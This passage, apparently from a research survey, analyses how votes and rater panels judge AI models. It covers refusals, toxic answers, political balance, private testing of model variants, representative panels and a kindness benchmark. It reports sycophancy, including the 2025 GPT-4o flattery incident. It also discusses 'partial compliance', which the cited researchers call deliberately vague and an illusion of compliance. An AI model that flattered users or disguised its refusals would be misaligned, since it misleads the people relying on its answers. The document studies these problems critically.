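Ethical refusals won 11% of the time when OpenAI's moderation tool, which detects content such as hate speech and violence, flagged the request, and 7% of the time when it didn't. The tool flagged 30% of the requests that led to these refusals. Refusals won most often on hate speech, at 17%, but that is only about seven wins out of 41. The unflagged requests included light-hearted jokes and help with cheating in video games. A voter who cares about preventing harm may still object to a refusal of such a request because she sees nothing harmful in it.

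Votes on the flagged requests are harder to interpret because, on Arena, the person who judges a refusal is always the person who made the request. Someone who asks how to open a neighbour's lock wants instructions, and the neighbour has no vote. The 8% therefore measures how much people like having their own requests refused, not whether the public thinks the model should have refused.

Pasch's votes also concern older chatbots, from 2023 and early 2024, which often refused in stock phrases. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), which used GPT-5.5 to classify 3,200 answers, reports that most newer models still justify refusals on ethical grounds, which shifts the blame onto the user. The dislike Pasch measured may well persist, but his percentages should not be applied to current models.

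### Judge models, toxic answers and the market for risky requests

In a companion study, Pasch had two judge models, GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B, compare the same pairs of answers. The judge models declared far fewer ties than people did, which raises all the win rates calculated from their verdicts. Wins per loss is therefore a fairer way to compare their verdicts with people's votes.

| Wins per loss | People | GPT-4o | Llama 3 70B |
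|---|---|---|---|
| Normal answer | 1.09 | 1.05 | 1.09 |
| Technical refusal | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.37 |
| Ethical refusal | 0.16 | 0.62 | 0.46 |

Both judge models penalised ethical refusals, but much less than people did. They also penalised ethical refusals less than technical ones, the reverse of what people did. Pasch suspects that safety training taught the judge models to favour ethical refusals, although he did not test this. Another possible explanation is that people were judging refusals of their own requests, while the judge models were not. Recruited raters who judge other people's requests can help to separate the two explanations, and the next section describes a controlled experiment on refusals.

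In *EvalTree*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern while looking for models' weaknesses. Their method sorts the questions in a test into a tree of increasingly narrow skills and ranks the models separately at each branch. When they applied it to Arena votes on 64 models, Zephyr-7B-β and Alpaca 13B, two small open models from 2023, ranked well above GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 in a branch about inclusive and ethical communication. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 19.5% of the requests in this branch as toxic, compared with 4.7% across the whole dataset.

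The researchers then took every comparison in which the tool flagged only one answer as toxic. Voters preferred the toxic answer in 51% of these comparisons and the other answer in 28%, and declared a tie in the rest. In the strange branch, they preferred the toxic answer 87% of the time and the other answer 3% of the time. The branch percentages could come from as few as 38 comparisons, with 33 wins for the toxic answer and one for the other. Zeng and colleagues had also noticed the branch because its ranking looked wrong, so it is probably an extreme case. The figures for the whole dataset are better evidence, and there voters still preferred the toxic answer almost twice as often as the other.

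A person who wants an offensive joke answers Arena's question truthfully by voting for the model that tells one. Zeng and colleagues call Arena's method flawed because voters' preferences diverge from the values that developers intend, but the mistake is to treat the ranking as a guide to good conduct.

Kireyev and Vitorino (2025), in *User preferences for large language model refusals*, treat a refusal as one product feature among others. They used Arena data to fit a discrete choice model, a statistical model that estimates how much people care about each feature from the options they pick. Their version covers both whether users send a risky request and which answer they choose, given that an AI model may refuse. Proprietary models gave better answers than open models but refused more often, which allowed weaker open models to compete for users with risky requests. They conclude that forcing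 every AI model to follow the same moderation policy could further concentrate the market in favour of proprietary models.

This result also matters for rankings. If a weaker model can win votes by answering requests that a stronger one refuses, its score reflects both the quality of its answers and its permissiveness. How much permissiveness affects the score depends on how many risky requests voters send.

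### Who votes, and on what

Arena's voters choose to visit the site and write their own prompts, so Arena samples neither the public nor the questions people face. In *Who Defines "Best"?*, Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026) examined 135,634 votes on 53 models from April to July 2025. About 30% of the prompts concerned software development and AI. Users like to test models by asking how many times the letter r occurs in "strawberry", so that question appeared 205 times with small variations.

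The mix of topics affects the ranking. None of the eight Claude models in the data ranked in the overall top 20, but three ranked in the top five for processing and analysing data. A site that attracted more accountants and fewer programmers could therefore rank the models differently, even if its users voted just as sincerely.

More than 1,000 prompts contained only a greeting such as "hi there". The replies often hardly differed, yet voters picked a winner in 79% of these cases, compared with 72.5% in the dataset as a whole. These votes may be as arbitrary as the scores that one PRISM rater gave to a greeting. If so, they mostly cancel out, but if voters consistently like a particular tone, these votes will affect the ranking.

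Some mathematics problems have a known answer, so votes on them can be checked for accuracy, which is rarely possible with moral questions. Jung and colleagues found 2,773 such prompts and had GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash mark both answers to each. They kept the 2,143 prompts on which the two judge models agreed, which may have removed some of the hardest problems. In the 23% of these where only one answer was right, voters chose it 74% of the time. The remaining 26% may include ties as well as votes for the wrong answer. Voters made mistakes on complicated formulas and on calculations that required precision, such as discounts and taxes.

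Both answers were right in another 67% of the prompts, and voters still picked a winner in 56% of those. Jung and colleagues used GPT-5.2 to describe the style of the winning answers. It labelled half of them concise and almost half elaborate, so voters evidently preferred different styles.

Moral advice often depends on facts, such as whether the law protects people who report fraud. Voters who overlook errors in arithmetic will probably overlook some errors about these facts too.

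### Taking sides in political disputes

Jung and colleagues also looked at questions on which reasonable people disagree. Three judge models, deciding by majority vote, identified 1,158 prompts that involved a political or historical dispute among 2,895 about history and geopolitics. In one, the user asked which country is right, Israel or Palestine. Votes on these prompts make up less than 1% of the dataset. Of the 2,316 answers, the judge models classified only 139 as taking a position and 22 as refusals, and the rest as presenting several views.

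In 81 cases, voters chose between an answer that took a position and one that presented several views. The answer that took a position won 54% of the time. Jung and colleagues had expected voters to favour the balanced answers, but found no statistically significant preference. They report a p-value of 0.25, which matches a one-sided test. A two-sided test gives about 0.5, meaning that if voters had no preference, a gap at least this large would appear about half the time.

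This is weak evidence that voters are indifferent. With 81 votes, a test would miss a true preference of 60 to 40 more than half the time. The labels are also uncertain, because the three people who checked them agreed only moderately on which answers took a position.

The comparison also combines answers that take opposite positions. A voter who sympathises with the Palestinians may reward an answer that takes their side and reject one that takes Israel's. Across many such voters, the two reactions would cancel out, and the combined result would be close to 50% even if every voter cared intensely about the dispute. To find out whether people value balance, an evaluator would need to know each voter's view and show them both answers that support it and answers that contradict it.

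Votes between a balanced answer and one that takes a side do not show whether people think a chatbot ought to take sides. A student who needs arguments for an essay will prefer the balanced answer, and someone who wants a quick verdict may prefer the other, even if both agree on how an AI system should treat political disputes.

### Flattery

Sycophancy is the tendency of a model to agree with users or give them undeserved praise. In 2023, Sharma and colleagues published early evidence that human judgments encourage it. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) reports that Sharma and colleagues found sycophancy to be widespread in commercial assistants, and that people and reward models often preferred well-written sycophantic answers. Many later papers repeated the explanation that models flatter because raters like it.

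An incident at OpenAI made the explanation more convincing. On 25 April 2025, the company updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and users soon complained that it praised almost anything they wrote. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. On 2 May, it explained that the update had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main signal, which had kept sycophancy in check, and it acknowledged that user feedback can favour agreeable answers. Before the release, the model had done well in automated tests and small user trials. Some expert testers had felt that it behaved slightly oddly, but OpenAI released it anyway.

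In the trials, users' immediate reactions did not reveal the problem. OpenAI had changed several things at once, so it is impossible to tell from this incident how much of the flattery came from the ratings.

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta (2026) have since measured the preference directly in *From Preference Data to Personalization*. Their grader uses a judge model to classify the user's claim as valid, invalid, contested or something else, and then to rate each answer on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. In two checks with a total of 398 examples, the grader matched human judgments about 92% of the time.

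The researchers' main measure is the share of comparisons the more agreeable answer won, minus the share the less agreeable answer won. In 12,759 Arena comparisons, the more agreeable answer won 28.4% and the less agreeable one won 19.8%, a margin of 8.6 points. In the rest, the two answers were equally agreeable. The researchers repeated the analysis on Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset and on Community Alignment, a dataset of comparisons by annotators in five countries that was designed to capture differences in values.

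| Margin in favour of the more agreeable answer, in points | Arena | HH-RLHF | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +8.6 | +10.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.2 | +14.5 | +4.1 |
| Contested moral or interpersonal claims | +19.6 | +14.7 | +3.3 |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +23.4 | +3.4 | −2.3 |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the preference for agreement is weak and concentrated where agreement is often appropriate. This fairly summarises the three datasets together, but it does not fit moral claims on Arena. There, the margin in favour of agreement was larger for invalid moral claims than for any other type of claim in their main comparison, including valid factual claims. If the woman who asked about the expense claims had added that a true friend would forge the receipts, Arena's voters would probably have leaned towards a chatbot that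 agreed with her. The margin was also larger when more was at stake for the user (16.3 points, compared with 7.8 for claims of little consequence).

The 23.4 figure is imprecise. The researchers show results only for groups of more than 100 comparisons, and with 100 the margin of error would be about plus or minus 13 points. A sample of that size would be enough to show that voters prefer agreement on these claims, but not that they prefer it more than on valid ones. The margins are also simple differences, not adjusted for model quality, so some of the agreeable answers may have won because they came from better models.

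The datasets probably differ because of who was judging. Arena voters read answers to their own claims, so a pleasing answer is one that agrees with them. As with refusals, these voters have the most to gain from a pleasing answer. The crowdworkers behind HH-RLHF only played the part of users, and Community Alignment may have encouraged its annotators to think about values.

It is less clear that such preferences make models sycophantic. Yang and colleagues ran three existing sycophancy tests on three families of open models after each stage of training, including supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate sample answers, and the preference training that follows it. After fine-tuning, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they were after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine combinations of model and test,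 by an average of 4.2 points.

These were small models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and companies with more user feedback may train theirs differently. Still, the result is a serious objection to blaming voters for sycophancy. Yang and colleagues point out that the usual explanation puts responsibility on users, even though developers choose the training data and profit when flattered users keep coming back. On a leaderboard, however, a model that flatters voters stands to gain votes regardless of where it learned to.

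### What style control leaves in the score

Arena's style control already corrects for some of the ways in which an answer can please without being better. It adds terms to the Bradley–Terry fit:

ln(odds that A beats B) = s_A − s_B + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …

Each x is the difference between the two answers in one measurable feature, such as length or the amount of formatting, and each β is the weight voters give to that feature. The fit estimates the weights and the strengths together. Suppose x is the difference in length divided by the combined length, and its weight is 0.6. An answer twice as long as its rival gets an advantage of 0.2, which turns an even contest into a 55% chance of winning. Style control attributes this advantage to length and leaves it out of the model's strength.

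Other leaderboards use the same technique. The *SEAL Showdown Tech Report*, from the data company Scale, describes a leaderboard that adjusts for length, formatting and loading time. It reports that users have strong preferences about length and formatting.

Adjusting for length and formatting does not remove the effect of refusals, since Pasch held length constant and still found a large penalty. It does not correct for flattery or for errors that voters missed either. The adjustment also gives each feature a single weight for all voters. In the mathematics votes, where some winners were concise and others elaborate, the weight for length could be near zero even if most voters cared about length.

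An operator could have a judge model label refusals and agreement with the user, then add a term for each to the ranking model. The difficulty is deciding which effects to remove. Correcting for headings is uncontroversial because few people think more headings alone make an answer better. But whether a refusal deserves to lose votes is a moral question that depends on the request. Correcting for agreement would have the same problem, because it would take credit away from models that agree with users who are right.

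### Private testing

Developers can also use votes to decide which version of a model to release. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that Meta tested 27 private variants on Arena in the month before it released Llama 4. Google tested ten between January and March 2025, and academic laboratories tested none. A company that tests many variants can publish the one with the best score and withdraw the rest. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes with these companies on Arena, and they disclose this.

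In a test of how much difference a second attempt can make, two identical copies of Cohere's Aya Vision 8B, submitted under different names, scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of the larger Aya Vision 32B scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

The size of the advantage is disputed. Singh and colleagues give inconsistent figures for their own simulation, a gain of about 100 points from ten variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 variants in another. A rebuttal, *Feedback on Figure 7*, objects that the simulation draws scores from a bell curve, so the result depends entirely on how wide a curve the researchers assumed. In the rebuttal's own simulation, the differences among 50 identical variants were negligible.

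A short calculation explains much of the disagreement. If all the variants are equally good and their scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of σ, the best of N scores will exceed the average by about

c × σ, where c is 0.56 for two variants, 1.5 for ten and 2.0 for 27.

The identical copies of Aya Vision had margins of error of about 21 points, which implies a standard deviation (σ) of about 11 points. With scores that uncertain, the best of 27 variants would gain about 21 points by luck alone. If the margin were 5 points, as it is for a leading model with many votes, the best variant would gain only about 5 points.

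In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena argues that the bias disappears quickly as new votes come in. It promised to state explicitly that all developers may test several variants. If a developer tests more than ten at once, LMArena also promised to mark the released model's score as provisional until the model has collected 2,000 new votes after its release. In an earlier reply on social media, LMArena stressed that it publishes a score only for the model that the company releases. The software developer Simon Willison found this disappointing, because companies could still try dozens of models, publish the winner's score and keep the others secret.

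New votes correct for luck, but the variants may also differ in ways that voters notice, and more votes won't remove those differences. A company that tests 27 variants may have some that refuse more readily and some that flatter more. If it releases the one that wins the most votes, it is likely to choose one that refuses less and agrees more, even if nobody intended this. Training on Arena data can also create differences that more votes won't remove. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of such data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a set of test questions drawn from Arena, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but it improved little on other tasks.

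## Recruited panels: how the choice of raters and questions changes the result

Arena's operators know little about who votes, and the voters write their own questions. Researchers who recruit raters can record each person's age, country and politics and show everyone the same answers. They must also decide whom to recruit and what to show them, and both decisions affect the scores.

### PRISM and the meanings of truthfulness

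For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues recruited 1,500 English speakers, born in 75 countries, through Prolific, a company that pays people to take part in research. They matched one British and one American sample to the census by age, ethnicity and gender. Elsewhere they set quotas so that each region of the world supplied a similar number of people.

Each rater had six conversations: two about anything they liked, two about something important to them, and two about something controversial in their community. Up to four language models answered the opening message of each conversation. The rater scored each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The researchers recorded the slider's position as a number from 1 to 100, which the rater did not see.

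Before the conversations, participants said in a survey what they considered important in an AI model. They broadly agreed on factual, fluent and helpful answers, with average importance between 86 and 89 out of 100. They disagreed about whether it was important for a model to align with values (an average of 54, with a standard deviation of 26). These priorities correlated only weakly with the reasons people later gave for preferring an answer. Kirk and colleagues suggest that the particular conversations or models may be responsible. For example, someone who cares about accuracy has no reason to cite it when all four answers are accurate.

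Participants also wrote a short set of instructions for an ideal AI model. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, sorted all 1,500 sets of instructions by the values they mentioned. Truthfulness was the most common value, requested by 49% of participants, and no other value reached 25%.

Most of these people asked for "factual" or "accurate" answers. Those who said more had different ideas of truth. Some wanted the model to present every side and let them draw the conclusion. Others wanted reliable sources or the consensus of experts, and a smaller group cited peer review and fact-checking. A few wanted unpopular claims that they thought were suppressed by political correctness. A model could not satisfy all of them when asked whether a vaccine is safe, yet each could sincerely vote for the answer they considered more truthful. In one PRISM conversation,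 a participant dismissed factually correct replies about COVID vaccines as propaganda.

Participants disagreed about other requests. Of the 15% who mentioned human-like behaviour, 57% wanted it and 33% rejected it. Of the 11% who mentioned safety restrictions, 65% wanted them and 23% objected to them.

The percentages are approximate, because a second coder who independently labelled a tenth of the replies agreed only moderately with the first (a kappa of 0.49). The replies averaged 40 words, so they record what came to mind first, and some of the 51% who did not mention truthfulness may have taken it for granted.

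Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale also checked 50 of the conversations. Only 12 of the responses they looked at made factual claims, and nine of those 12 contained an error. In two cases the user had chosen the answer with the most mistakes. This is a tiny sample, but it fits the Arena votes on mathematics, where voters often missed wrong answers.

### Rankings that change with age

Prolific runs a leaderboard called HUMAINE. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) describes HUMAINE's first 23,404 participants, recruited in Britain and the United States in 22 groups defined by age, ethnicity or politics. Petrova, Gordon and Blindow all work for Prolific, which benefits if developers conclude that careful recruitment matters.

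Participants chose a topic and sent the same messages to two anonymous models for at least three turns. They then picked a winner, or declared a tie, on four qualities and overall. A Bradley–Terry model with an added term for ties estimated one strength for each model and an adjustment for each group. The researchers then weighted the results to match the census.

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came first of 28 models, but the other models' ranks depended on who was judging. A model's rank in an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium was first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those over 55. In Britain, it was second in the younger group and tenth in the older one.

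Some of these shifts don't reflect a real difference in taste. Many of the lower-ranked models were statistically indistinguishable, so small changes in their scores could move them several places. The statistical method also pulls groups with little data towards the overall ranking, which may hide some differences between ethnic groups. In a later version of the data, cut down to 15 models, *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) reports 14,266 votes from one ethnic group and 1,392 from another. Participants also chose their own topics, so older people may have preferred different models partly because they asked different questions.

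The HUMAINE result most relevant to values is that participants declared a tie on "Trust, Ethics & Safety" in 65% of comparisons, but an overall tie in only 10%. Petrova and colleagues attribute the high tie rate to the ambiguity of that quality. Another likely reason is that most everyday conversations give a model no occasion to behave unethically. Recruiting more people would not solve that problem, so an evaluator who wants to compare models' ethics has to supply questions that bring out a difference.

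### Differences between groups and within them

A difference between group averages can be statistically certain and still reveal little about any member of the group. For a yes-or-no judgment, the share of the variation that group membership explains is

Σ w_g (p_g − p)² / (p(1 − p))

where w_g is the group's share of the raters, p_g is the share of the group that says yes, and p is the share of all raters who do. In Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale's analysis, 23% of people asked for a kind or supportive model, and men were 12.5 percentage points less likely to do so than other participants. If men made up half the sample, about 17% of them asked for it, compared with 29% of everyone else. The chance of seeing so large a gap by accident is below one in a thousand, yet gender explains only about 2% of the variation.

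HUMAINE cannot provide a full comparison of this kind. Its 119,890 judgments come from about 24,000 comparisons with five questions each, so the average participant compared one pair of models. With only one vote per person on each question, the data cannot show whether a group's members firmly disagree with each other or are each unsure.

Giving several people the same answers to judge removes the effect of topic. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, AAAI 2026) reports a study of this kind, with 1,095 people in the United States and Germany recruited through Prolific. Each person judged five answers from a pool of 1,761, with about three raters per answer. All the questions concerned gender, and a model without safety training wrote the responses, so many of the answers were offensive. Raters scored each answer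 from 1 to 5 on toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotyping and helpfulness.

| Raters | Compared with | Difference in ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Men | Women | 18% lower on toxicity, 21% lower on stereotyping |
| Conservatives | Liberals | 28% higher on sensitivity, 27% higher on emotional awareness |
| Black raters | White raters | 58% higher on sensitivity, 44% higher on emotional awareness |
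| Aged 51–60 | Aged 18–30 | 41% lower on helpfulness |

These percentages come from an ordinal regression, which normally compares odds. If they are changes in odds, the changes in probability are smaller. For example, "18% lower" would mean that where a woman had a 50% chance of giving at least a certain toxicity mark, a similar man had a 45% chance. The largest increase in the table would raise a 50% chance to 61%, and the largest decrease would lower it to 37%.

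Members of the same group also disagreed with one another. Ali and colleagues measured their agreement on toxicity with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Alpha ranged from 0.33 among conservatives to 0.44 among Black raters, and was 0.38 among both men and women. A developer who replaced a mixed panel with an all-female one would change the average rating slightly, but the new panel would still disagree about most answers. Some of the disagreement probably comes from raters being inconsistent, but nobody in this study rated an answer twice, so we don't know how much.

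### Rating scales and disagreement

Ali and colleagues then trained seven open models on different versions of these ratings and had GPT-4o-mini score the models' answers. Models trained on women's ratings wrote answers that were 0.035 less toxic on the researchers' scale than those of models trained on men's ratings. For emotional awareness, models trained on liberals' ratings scored 0.049 higher than models trained on conservatives' ratings, and models trained on White raters' ratings scored 0.046 higher than models trained on Black raters' ratings.

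The technical choices had larger effects on toxicity.

| Treatment of the ratings | Reduction in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Five-point scale, every rating kept | 0.242 |
| Three-point scale | 0.225 |
| Two-point scale, neutral ratings dropped | 0.198 |
| Average rating for each answer | 0.229 |
| Majority rating | 0.158 |
| One rater's mark for each answer | 0.146 |
| Only answers on which all raters agreed | 0.039 |

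The researchers conclude that disagreement contains information and that discarding it makes models less safe. The row for average ratings suggests a narrower explanation. Averaging gives each answer a single number and removes any record of who dissented, but it did almost as well as keeping every rating. The improvement probably came from the finer gradation of the ratings. Unanimous answers may have produced a poor result because there were too few of them. Raters disagreed on 85% of the answers, which left only about 260 to train on.

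The comparison of groups depends on the judge model, GPT-4o-mini. Black and conservative raters had found the original answers more emotionally aware, yet models trained on their ratings scored lower on emotional awareness. Training may change a model less when raters are already satisfied with its answers. GPT-4o-mini may also apply a standard closer to that of White liberal raters. Its scores agreed with those of human experts 85% of the time, but testing this possibility would require Black and conservative raters to judge the trained models.

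### The answers on offer

Raters can express only the preferences that the available answers allow. If both answers about the expense claims advise reporting the friend, one politely and one bluntly, the votes cannot measure how many people would put loyalty first.

Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, measured how much this limits what researchers learn. The polling company YouGov recruited nationally representative samples, totalling 15,000 people, from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday requests, such as help with writing or travel plans, and chose among four answers to each. One was an ordinary answer from Meta's Llama model. The researchers had selected the other three so that two expressed opposite values and one was balanced.

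Most of the requests used two contrasts from the World Values Survey, an international study of what people believe: tradition and religion versus secular reasoning, and economic and physical security versus individual self-expression. In every country, the average person was near the middle, but many people leaned clearly towards each combination of values. Twenty-one language models, answering the same requests in English, almost always leaned towards secularism and self-expression. Their range covered only 41% of people's scores.

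The people's scores are noisier than the models', which exaggerates the difference between them. Each person saw only about seven requests for each contrast. Even if everyone had chosen at random among the three selected answers, about 95% of scores on a scale from 0 to 1 would have fallen between 0.2 and 0.8. But random choice cannot explain why the models all leaned the same way, which matters more for collecting preferences. When the researchers drew four answers from a model in the usual way, on average only 15% of the sets contained a traditional answer.

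Asking one model to write four answers together that "represent diverse values" raised the share of sets with a traditional answer to 60%. Standard training methods could not learn traditional or security-minded preferences well from PRISM's original answers, which came from 21 models, but did much better with varied answers from a single model.

Zhang and colleagues used this method to build Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons by people in the same five countries. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 sets of answers, so researchers can compare different people's views of the same answers. Written reasons accompany 44% of the judgments and help explain why people chose the answers they did. As the previous section described, agreeable answers had a much smaller advantage in this dataset than on Arena. That may be partly because the dataset's answers differ in values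 as well as in how far they agree with the user.

### Comparing the public with a written policy

OpenAI used a recruited panel to check its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes about 1,000 participants who could read English and lived in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. Each person reviewed 5 to 20 requests, ranked four answers to each and explained the ranking. GPT-4o wrote one answer, and the company generated the other three to cover different realistic opinions.

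OpenAI took the requests from scenarios where people could reasonably disagree about the Spec's values, such as fairness or presenting several political views. Participants also scored criteria for a good answer from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this).

OpenAI compared people's rankings with the Spec by having a reasoning model rank the same answers according to it. People agreed with the model about 80% of the time on average. Agreement was high on honesty, humility, fairness and objectivity. Disagreements were mostly about the limits of speech: political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

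If the 80% agreement figure counts pairs of answers, it is substantial, since two random rankings would agree on 50% of pairs. But it measures agreement with a model's reading of the Spec, and participants who read the Spec itself might have agreed with it more or less often. OpenAI acknowledges that the model that ranked the answers had already learned from human preferences, which probably influenced how it interpreted vague principles. Some of the agreement may therefore reflect earlier raters' tastes.

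OpenAI then turned the disagreements into proposed changes. In one method, a reasoning model wrote amendments and kept those that brought the ranker into closer agreement with the participants. In another, a researcher read the responses and drafted changes, and a model checked whether participants' explanations supported them. The researcher found some preferences that the automatic method missed, such as what participants wanted when a user hinted at suicide.

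The company adopted some proposals for the next version of the Spec, postponed others and rejected the rest for reasons of principle or practicality. It was cautious partly because people had judged single requests. Someone may reasonably want a chatbot to help with one persuasive political message but not to write a million of them, and a ranking of four answers to one request does not measure the second preference.

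OpenAI did not show the final proposals to the participants, so nobody knows whether they would have approved. It also looked for preferences that the whole panel shared and left disagreements between groups to later research, so the study does not show how much nationality or politics mattered. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* still lists collective alignment as one of the ways the company gathers public feedback.

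### A controlled test of refusals

On Arena, ethical refusals almost always lost to normal answers, but the voters were judging refusals of their own requests. In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied refusals by assigning 480 Americans from Prolific both a request and a reason for making it. One request was for classic jokes. In the innocent version, the participant was a humorist compiling a coffee-table book. In the malicious version, the participant wanted to reuse the jokes in ways that might offend particular groups.

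The researchers compared five kinds of response:

- a flat refusal
- a refusal with reasons
- a refusal that offered information on a safer, related topic
- partial compliance, which gave general information without usable details and never said that it was refusing
- full compliance.

Each participant judged eight exchanges, for a total of 3,840. The model complied fully in four of the eight and gave each of the four other types of response once. Some participants saw the model help with the innocent requests and refuse the malicious ones, and others saw the reverse. Participants rated each response on seven-point scales for qualities such as helpfulness, ethical appropriateness and frustration.

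People rated full compliance highest, even when they had a malicious motive. Partial compliance came next, and lowered positive ratings less than half as much as a flat refusal did. Refusals that gave reasons scored slightly higher than those that changed the topic, especially on transparency.

Zheng and colleagues compare partial compliance to the polite evasions people use to avoid an awkward "no". Partial compliance gives the user general information on the topic and spares them an explicit rejection. The experiment changed both at once, so it cannot show which mattered more. Testing a response that gave the same information but openly stated what the model was withholding would separate the two effects.

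That comparison matters because partial compliance is somewhat deceptive. The researchers describe it as deliberately vague and say it creates an illusion of compliance. About half of PRISM's participants asked for truthfulness, and many people wanted a model to admit what it does not know. A chatbot trained on ratings like these could learn to hide its refusals from users who say they want candour.

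The assigned motive explained almost none of the variation in ratings. The best predictor was how well the response matched the participant's expectations, but this is a weak explanation. Participants rated the match themselves in the same questionnaire, so a person who disliked the response would probably give it low marks on both questions.

The design offers better reasons why motive mattered so little. The requests were worded neutrally, and the researchers had screened every response for harmful content, so participants with a malicious motive were approving of a model that gave them harmless jokes. They were also rating how well the response served their assigned aim, and the researchers could not check whether they stayed in character. But refusals did lower ratings more when the participant had a malicious aim.

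The experiment leaves open the question raised by Arena's votes, because its participants still played the person making the request. To find out whether the public approves when an AI refuses to explain how to open a neighbour's lock, researchers would have to ask people to imagine themselves as the neighbour, or assign them no particular role.

### Does demographic balance make a panel representative?

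Some researchers hope to make preference data more democratic by borrowing from citizens' assemblies, which choose members by sortition, or random selection within quotas. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (Sana, Wu and Wells, 2026) applied the idea to 1,394 PRISM raters. It set quotas based on the US population for ethnicity, religion, marital status, education, employment, gender and age, and looked for panels of 145 people that came within 10% of each quota.

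Many possible panels meet the quotas, so an algorithm chooses among them by lottery. It sets the odds so that the person least likely to be selected has the best chance possible, then does the same for the next least likely person, and so on. Otherwise, someone with an unusual combination of characteristics could have almost no chance of being selected.

The researchers trained one model only on the ratings of a panel drawn in this way. They trained another on everyone's ratings, but weighted each rater by her chance of being selected:

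weighted error = (1/145) × Σ π_i L_i

Here π_i is rater i's chance of selection, and L_i is the model's average error in predicting her choices. The error for a single panel, averaged over every panel the lottery could draw, equals this weighted error. Both methods therefore aim for the same balance, but the second uses all the data.

The test used a constitution of 75 principles that about 1,000 Americans had helped to write. GPT-5.2 turned the principles into 3,000 questions and ranked the models' answers. The model trained on the panel beat the one trained on the unweighted pool 61.8% of the time. The model trained on the weighted pool beat that same unweighted model only 52.0% of the time.

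Sana and colleagues interpret this as support for demographic balance, but if balance were responsible for most of the improvement, weighting should have produced a similar gain. The panel's model also had a tenth as much data and the same number of training steps, so it was trained on each comparison about 20 times, compared with twice for the full pool. When the researchers shortened its training so that the models had changed by similar amounts, it still came first, but even then it had been trained on each comparison about 12 times.

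The panel was also drawn only once, and a different panel might have done worse. The margins of error cover variation in GPT-5.2's rankings but not in who the lottery selected. The 2-point gain from weighting also has another possible cause. The weighted method gave each rater the same total influence before applying the demographic weights, while the unweighted method gave more influence to those who had made more comparisons. Training on several randomly chosen panels of 145 would have shown how much of the advantage came from the quotas.

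The panel matched American demographics, but only 56 of its 145 members came from PRISM's US sample and 27 came from the British one, which raises a further doubt. The panel's model still beat a model trained on 230 raters from PRISM's representative US sample 57.6% of the time, on principles that Americans had written.

Balancing a panel can correct its composition, but it cannot make the members typical of their groups. Suppose the public is half men and half women, and 50% of men and 70% of women think a chatbot should advise talking to the friend before reporting him, so the true figure for the public is 60%. A panel that is 80% male would give 54%, and weighting the sexes equally would correct it to 60%.

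Now suppose that people who sign up for paid research are stricter, so that only 30% of the men and 50% of the women on the panel favour talking first. The unweighted result is 34%, and weighting men and women equally raises it to 40%. This removes 6 points of error and leaves 20. Recruiting a larger panel from the same website would reduce random error but would not remove those 20 points.

Quotas work best when demographic groups differ sharply and their members think alike. In these studies, gender, politics and ethnicity had modest effects, and people in the same group disagreed widely. Sana and colleagues themselves call quotas imperfect proxies for values.

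Balance still helps because it stops the most available raters from deciding the result on their own. If young people dominated HUMAINE, for example, its ranking would have a different runner-up, and possibly a different winner. Raters can also be chosen for how much their answers would add. In *Who Should We Listen to More?*, Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026) propose spending part of a limited budget for human judgments on people whose preferences an AI simulator predicts badly, though they tested the idea mainly on invented personas.

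An evaluator who claims that a panel represents the public's values could test this by giving the panel questions about religion, authority, fairness and personal freedom from nationally representative surveys. Comparing the answers would show whether the panel's members resemble the public on the values at issue. The evaluator could also set quotas or weights by those answers, as well as by age and gender.

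## Judging answers against a named value

Even when a panel matches the public perfectly, each rater must decide what makes an answer good. An evaluator can narrow the question by naming a value, such as kindness, and asking which answer shows more of it. The score then depends on how the raters understand kindness and whether they can tell it apart from good writing.

### How EigenBench measures kindness

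EigenBench, in which language models judge one another, starts with a group of models, a constitution and a set of scenarios. Chang and colleagues' constitution for "universal kindness" has eight criteria. One favours the answer that considers everyone it might affect, and another favours the answer that seems to come from "actual caring rather than performative concern". Chang and colleagues also wrote constitutions for conservatism and for deep ecology, a philosophy that values all living things for their own sake. Most of the scenarios are questions from the Reddit forum AskReddit, such as what the purpose of life is.

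Each comparison has four steps:

1. Two models answer the same scenario. They do not see the constitution or know that anyone will judge them.
2. A judge model from the same group reads the constitution and writes a reflection on each answer separately, without knowing which model wrote it.
3. The judge sees both answers and both reflections. For each criterion, it picks an answer or declares a tie.
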